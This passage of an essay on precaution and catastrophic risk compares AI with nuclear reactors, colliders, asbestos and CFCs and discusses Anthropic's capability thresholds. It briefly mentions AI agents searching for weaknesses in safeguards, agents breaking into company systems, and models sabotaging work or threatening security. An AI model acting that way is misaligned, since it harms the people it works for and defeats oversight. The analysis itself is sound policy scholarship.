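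Only the first link, making the bacteria, requires a new capability. Critics can dispute any of the other links, such as whether the bacteria would find enough food, and biologists can test some of those links without making anything alive. The scientists did not need to guess at motives, because bacteria have none. Several of the scientists had hoped to create mirror-image cells, so they were arguing against their own interests.

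This precaution requires giving up little, because nobody is making money from mirror-image bacteria and most of the medical benefits are available without them. An equally early halt to AI would have meant giving up products that more than a billion people now use. Assessors of AI could still use the same method, assuming the capability and then setting out everything that follows in steps that a specialist could challenge.

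### Thresholds instead of dates

People who disagree about when an ability will arrive, whether next year or in 2050, may still agree on what to do if it does. Capability thresholds like OpenAI's are based on this idea. They commit a developer to stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has a specified ability. This also largely answers Nordmann's objection, because the developer has to act only if the ability appears.

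Anthropic adopted the first well-known version in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, mainly against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters for requests about such weapons, which is some evidence that a promise of this kind can change what a company does.

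But a threshold does not remove the need to forecast, because safeguards take time to build. If a safeguard takes L months and the relevant ability doubles every d months, the ability grows during the work by a factor of

2^(L/d)

If a safeguard takes a year to put in place, the ability it guards against grows about 3.3-fold in that time if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. At the faster rate, the developer has to start when its models are only a tenth of the way to the threshold. Time horizons may not track the ability in question, but the faster AI improves, the earlier somebody has to act on a prediction.

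Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by requiring a sixfold buffer between current models and the danger level. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it did not think the science of testing could support one. In the same revision, it stopped treating a model's ability to copy and maintain itself as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, was not dangerous enough to require them. The company may have been right, and people should revise their plans as they learn. But if a developer can revise a threshold as its models approach it, its promise is much weaker than the original wording suggested.

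### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. The first of its two main reasons was that nobody could tell for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but found it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act on evidence that had not convinced its own staff.

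The other reason was competition. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It now argued that if careful developers paused and careless ones did not, the careless ones would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

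| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters and security, or better | Show that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses | Show the same for well-funded groups |
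| Sabotage work in a way that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Show that the models will not do so |
| Compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one | Log critical development work, test the models' behaviour and pursue much stronger security | Show that even state-backed attackers, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

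The company says it cannot commit to the right-hand column by itself. It still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of everyone else in building a model that meets the last threshold, or if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It has made no such promise for the most likely situation, a close race in which some rivals are careless.

The argument about competition is serious, and it is about safeguards rather than capabilities. The old policy was based on the assumption that one company's safeguards would reduce the danger a good deal, which is doubtful if a rival soon releases a similar model without them. But any developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The revision kept the conditions about capabilities but weakened what the company committed to do if they were met.

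In November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the last threshold in the table, the one for AI-accelerated progress. By then the threshold covered expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

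Thresholds were supposed to let people avoid this kind of forecast. Anthropic's forecast is easier to defend than a guess about 2050, because it covers a much shorter period and the company has access to its own data. Waiting for proof could also leave too little time to prepare. But declaring the threshold met was probably easier in November than it would have been under the old policy, because doing so now has fewer consequences.

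Outsiders cannot test an expectation the way they can test a model, especially when the company has redacted most of the best evidence. A developer could just as easily cite its expectations to explain why it had not reached a threshold. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing how large a speed-up it expects and by when, so that others could score the forecast as the tournament's organisers scored theirs.

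## Would the same reasoning condemn other technologies?

People can score a forecast that gives a size and a date. They cannot score the claim that AI might one day destroy humanity, which stays true however many years pass without a disaster. The same claim is true of many technologies already in use. This is the starting point of the parity argument, according to which people must judge a form of reasoning the same way wherever its premises hold equally well. The reasoning in question has four steps:

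1. The technology might cause a disaster from which humanity could not recover.
2. Nobody can show that this is impossible.
3. The loss would be so great that no benefit could make up for it.
4. People should therefore stop developing the technology.

The first three steps of the argument are also true of nuclear reactors, which might spread the means of fighting a nuclear war, and of genetically modified crops, which might expose everyone who eats them to a toxin that assessors missed. If the argument justifies stopping AI, it also justifies stopping reactors and modified crops.

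The same reasoning that would rule out modified crops and nuclear power would also rule out whatever replaced them, so it cannot help anyone choose between the options. A conventionally bred wheat might turn out to be toxic, and countries might go to war over the minerals in solar panels. This problem remains even for people who would welcome the case against the first two technologies. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on modified crops, and Germany has closed its reactors.

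The philosopher Don Howard calls this way of thinking the "apocalypse fallacy", and his *Apocalyptomania* finds it in arguments against AI, nuclear power, particle colliders and experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. Howard concludes that cost-benefit arguments about rare disasters are always bad. That goes too far, because astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids quite well, and Howard himself would have let physicists do more calculations about the collider.

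### When the ban might also be a catastrophe

In 2002 Neil Manson examined what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the mere possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe is enough to justify banning it. It resembles Pascal's wager, in which any chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the reward would be infinite. The usual reply to Pascal is that there might instead be a god who punishes believers.

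Manson's objection has the same form. A ban on reactors might lead countries to burn more coal, and the extra warming might cause famines and then a nuclear war. The story is far-fetched, but the rule requires only that it be possible, so it forbids both the reactors and the ban. *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay on Manson, notes that the objection leaves weaker versions of the precautionary principle intact.

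An obvious fix is to ignore very small risks. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that a precautionary rule needs some such exemption, because otherwise the slightest increase in the risk of catastrophe could outweigh any benefit. But it also offers a proof that two kinds of exemption each violate a condition that a good rule should meet. Small risks can also add up. A government that ignores any risk below one in a million could approve 1,000 separate projects with a risk of 0.9 in a million each, for a combined risk of about 1 in 1,100.

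Hansson (2005), by contrast, accepted some mere-possibility arguments in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and is about to fire it at his own head for fun, "it might be loaded" is a good reason to stop, even if nobody has any reason to think it is. But people can invent such arguments without limit, so Hansson proposed two tests for finding the ones that matter.

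The test of alternative effects is whether the technology might just as plausibly have an equally important effect in the opposite direction. For example, insect-sized flying robots might make surprise attacks easier, but they might also prevent wars by giving countries better intelligence about each other. The test of alternative causes is whether the harm is just as likely without the technology. Critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but Hansson replied that almost any useful invention could do that.

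The pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger is unlikely to do any good, and the visitor will not get shot if he puts the pistol down. Unlike most speculative fears, this one has only one unknown link, because everyone knows how a loaded pistol kills. The visitor doesn't know whether there is a bullet in it, but he can find out by looking.

### Two fears that became calculations

Hansson later argued that science, combined with analysis of the argument, can defeat many claims based on mere possibility. Physicists have defeated two such claims about the end of the world this way.

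During the Second World War, scientists on the American bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the opinion that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculations on this risk in 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded.

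They began with a mechanism. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if a bomb heated it enough, nitrogen nuclei would react with each other and release energy. That energy might heat the next layer of air enough for the reaction to spread. But very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation that escapes through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if

energy released by the reactions > energy lost as radiation

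The physicists then asked whether the gains could exceed the losses at any temperature. They did not know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would react, so they assumed a rate far higher than they thought likely. They also made the most dangerous assumption wherever else they were unsure. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

The margin narrowed to a factor of about 1.6 as the air got hotter. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of roughly 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. Konopinski and his colleagues still asked for further work because their argument was complicated and they had few experiments to support it.

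Eight years later, American bomb designers expected the Castle Bravo test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because a form of lithium that they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen. The type of calculation probably mattered as well as luck. The designers had made a best estimate, which one overlooked reaction could ruin. The 1946 calculation set an upper limit and already assumed an extreme reaction rate, so an overlooked reaction was much less likely to change its conclusion.

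The second fear concerned the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva in which physicists smash protons together. According to some theories in which space has extra dimensions, these collisions could create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected them to evaporate almost instantly, but nobody had ever seen a black hole evaporate. Critics worried that one might instead persist and begin to swallow the Earth.

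In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed that the critics were right and the black holes would not evaporate, then worked out the consequences. They compared the collider with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that hit the Earth with even more energy. If collisions like these made dangerous black holes, the Earth should have been destroyed long ago.

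The comparison with cosmic rays is incomplete, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and, if it had no electric charge, might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole.

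The growth of a trapped black hole would depend on the distance beyond which gravity behaves in the ordinary way, without the effect of extra dimensions. Nobody knows this distance, so they considered the whole range:

- If it is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before it did noticeable damage to the Earth.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would already have created black holes that destroyed dense stars, yet astronomers can see such stars that are at least a billion years old.

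The two ranges overlap and together cover every possible distance. The calculation used the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, and both choices make the collider look more dangerous.

Both groups of physicists had a mechanism that limited what could happen, so they did not need to estimate the probability of the disaster or list every way a bomb or a collider might cause it. Rasmussen's argument about overheated fuel worked in much the same way.

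### When the calculation may be wrong

A calculation can contain a mistake, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the answer is a very small number. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report gives only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total is

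(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The safety argument for an earlier American collider took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 3 in 1,000.

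That argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the survival of the Earth and the stars, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. They corrected the calculation and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. But if the calculation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the total risk is 1 in 10 million, whether the calculation gives 10⁻⁴⁰ or zero.

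The weak point is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. If it is one in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the first example falls back to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what the value should be for the collider. A flawed proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous, as the corrected collider calculation shows. Choosing a sensible value means describing another pathway: which part of the argument might be wrong, and what would follow if it were.

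If two independent safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term shrinks to one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano offered several layers of argument, so the evidence from stars would be needed only if physicists were wrong about black hole evaporation. But two arguments that rely on the same theory of gravity could both fail if that theory is wrong.

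Critics asked whether the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody knows of a mechanism by which it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. As Hansson also argued, a fear needs at least the outline of a pathway before it is a reason to choose one action over another.

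The formula also applies to confident claims about AI, where allowing for a flawed argument makes both very high and very low estimates less extreme. Suppose a pessimist argues that the chance of extinction is 95 percent, but there is a 30 percent chance that the argument is flawed and a 10 percent chance of extinction if it is. The total is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30, or about 70 percent. Suppose a sceptic argues that the chance is one in a million, with a 10 percent chance of a flaw and a 5 percent chance of extinction if there is one. The total is then about 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the sceptic's figure.

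### What might set AI apart

Some people who fear AI say they do not rely on tiny probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares their warnings with those of the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. It argues that the larger the possible disaster, the less it should take for a warning to deserve attention. It responds to the objection that this principle would prohibit almost anything by arguing that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

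That is true even of many sceptics, since the median superforecaster's estimate for extinction caused by AI was just under 0.4%, almost four million times one in a billion. But Narayanan and Kapoor deny that such figures have any sound basis, so the reply works only if something about AI justifies them. People usually cite four features of AI as justification.

**Goal-directed action.** An AI agent can try another route when a safeguard blocks it, which a reactor or a gene drive cannot do. This makes safeguards less reliable than their failure rates would suggest, because the agent may search for a weakness they all share. Critics can accept that agents pursue the tasks people give them and still doubt that training produces lasting aims of the system's own. The experiments and incidents so far have not settled whether it does.

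Each new AI model can do things the last one could not, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades while engineers study it. In 2017 Howard dismissed this worry, arguing that companies were building only specialised systems because that was what the market wanted. That argument no longer holds, since a single model can now write software and prove theorems. The dispute is now over whether progress on problems with checkable answers will carry over to long, open-ended work against opponents.

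Leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people, whereas no power company aims to melt a core. Nielsen adds that AI companies also want to radically accelerate science and technology, and expects this to uncover new dangers as well as new cures. However, an aim only makes the first step, building such systems, more likely. Many physicists would have been delighted to see the collider make black holes, and the dispute was about what would happen next. AI developers also say they intend to keep their systems under control, and people disagree about whether they can.

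AI agents have broken into the systems of real companies, whereas nobody ever saw a small patch of air catch fire or a small black hole begin to grow. Sceptics can reply that faulty tests or missing safeguards contributed to several of these break-ins, and that people stopped them. Real incidents also do not distinguish AI from nuclear power, because reactors have melted down.

The most important difference between AI and reactors may be that no one has found a limit on the harm an AI system could do. A reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material, so engineers can calculate the worst release even if they do not know what will cause it. Nor has anyone found evidence for AI like the survival of old stars, which shows that the same conditions have already occurred in nature without disaster. These gaps are a reason to take the fear seriously, though they do not show that the harm would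 be unlimited.

With these premises, the case against AI is no longer a mere-possibility argument. It passes Hansson's test of alternative causes, because people cannot lose control of AI systems that do not exist. The test of alternative effects is harder to pass, since advanced AI might also save humanity, for example by stopping a pandemic. But delay would only postpone that benefit. If AI could prevent a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay would mean accepting an extra extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000. On this measure alone, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the extinction risk from AI by more than that. People can dispute both figures, but they can at least use evidence to do so.

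### Late warnings

Reactors and modified crops suit the parity argument partly because people still use them. Nielsen points out that the inventors of asbestos products, leaded petrol and CFCs (gases once common in fridges and spray cans) also meant to help, and that early critics had little success. A rule that would have dismissed those critics also has a problem.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured workers. Under a microscope, she wrote, its particles were sharp and glass-like. In 1906 a doctor named Murray told an official committee about a patient who said nine fellow workers had died. According to the agency, nobody checked the claim, and Murray treated the lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm. Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos until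 1998.

*Too little too late*, a history of Britain's 1931 asbestos regulations, objects that this account relies on hindsight. It finds only isolated references to the danger before the late 1920s, with no compelling medical evidence and no sustained demand for rules. This is a reasonable defence of officials who did not ban asbestos in 1906, but a weaker defence of not investigating the nine deaths. An investigation would have taken very little effort, and Deane had already suggested what sort of death statistics would help.

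CFCs are a harder case because, according to the European Environment Agency, nobody foresaw their effect on the ozone layer before 1974. A rule that required an identified pathway to harm before restricting a technology would therefore have allowed them. A rule against any technology that might be disastrous would have stopped them, but it would also have stopped every other refrigerant, including the poisonous ones that CFCs replaced.

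In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the pathway by which CFCs could damage the ozone layer. CFCs last so long that they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Nobody had yet observed the damage. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The loss was much worse than the theory had predicted because reactions on icy clouds sped up the process. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFC production. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UN estimate that action from that year avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

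Anyone who had insisted on evidence for every link would have waited at least until 1985, and the gases released in the meantime stayed in the air for decades. The table compares this demand with the rule at the opposite extreme:

| Case | What people could state | If they ban whatever might be disastrous | If they act only on a proven pathway | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor meltdown | Many accident sequences, with gaps | Ban | Require safeguards | Several meltdowns, none of them global |
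| Modified crops | Steps to harm that biologists can test | Ban | Allow most | Resistant weeds and pests, but no known danger to people who eat them |
| Bomb ignites the air, 1946 | A mechanism and a limit on it | Ban | Allow | No ignition |
| Collider black holes, 2008 | A mechanism, which old stars rule out | Ban | Allow | No harm |
| Asbestos, 1898 | Sharp dust and injured workers | Ban | Allow | Many deaths |
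| CFCs before 1974 | Nothing | Ban, along with the alternatives | Allow | Ozone loss |
| CFCs in 1974 | A whole chain, not yet observed | Ban | Allow | Ozone loss, then a treaty |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | Early links observed, later ones not | Ban | Allow | Unknown |

The rule against possible disasters gives the same answer for every technology, so it cannot be used to distinguish asbestos from the collider. The demand for proof would have allowed both asbestos and CFCs. A stated chain of events leading to harm, with some evidence behind it, would have justified at least counting asbestos deaths in 1898 and restricting CFC spray cans in 1974. It would not have caught CFCs before 1974. For such cases, the European Environment Agency suggests watching for warning signs such as persistence, which is how long a chemical stays in the environment. Chemists can measure persistence without knowing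 what harm it will lead to.

### False alarms

Acting on incomplete evidence will sometimes mean responding to a danger that does not exist. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often this has happened in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They updated a 2007 study by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner that collected 88 cases in which critics said regulators had overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected danger was not real.

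Only four cases qualified: a mass vaccination against swine flu, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and extra planting of American maize for fear of a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner classed 28 of the others as real risks, including ozone loss and asbestos in schools, and thought the evidence on another 32 was still unsettled. In 11 cases nobody had regulated anything, in 7 the critics had looked at only part of the risk, and in 6 the precaution would have created another risk.

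The study classed four of its 88 cases as false alarms, but the share of false alarms depends heavily on how the unsettled cases are counted. Among the 32 cases classed as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If half of the unsettled cases also turned out to be false alarms, the share would rise to 20 out of 64, or nearly a third. The 88 cases are also not a random sample, because they came from critics' lists of supposed overreactions.

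Some of the classifications are doubtful, and Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They list modified organisms as unsettled and nuclear power as a case in which critics had defined the risk too narrowly. Part of their reason for the nuclear classification is its cost, which is not a danger to health. They also say that the Reactor Safety Study ignored human error, but the study found it to be one of the main contributors to risk. Their result is good evidence that critics of regulation often dismiss warnings as false alarms too soon, but weak evidence of how often warnings in general are mistaken.

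The swine flu case shows that responding to a false alarm can cause harm. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at an American army base fell ill and one died, from a virus that resembled the one behind the deadly 1918 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. A rare nerve disease appeared in one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million of everyone else. At those rates, 200 to 400 vaccinated people developed the disease, compared with fewer than 40 if they had not been vaccinated.

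One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus returned. Officials thought distributing it at that point would take too long. Storing it would have spared most of the people who fell ill, but in a real epidemic the delay might have led to many more deaths.
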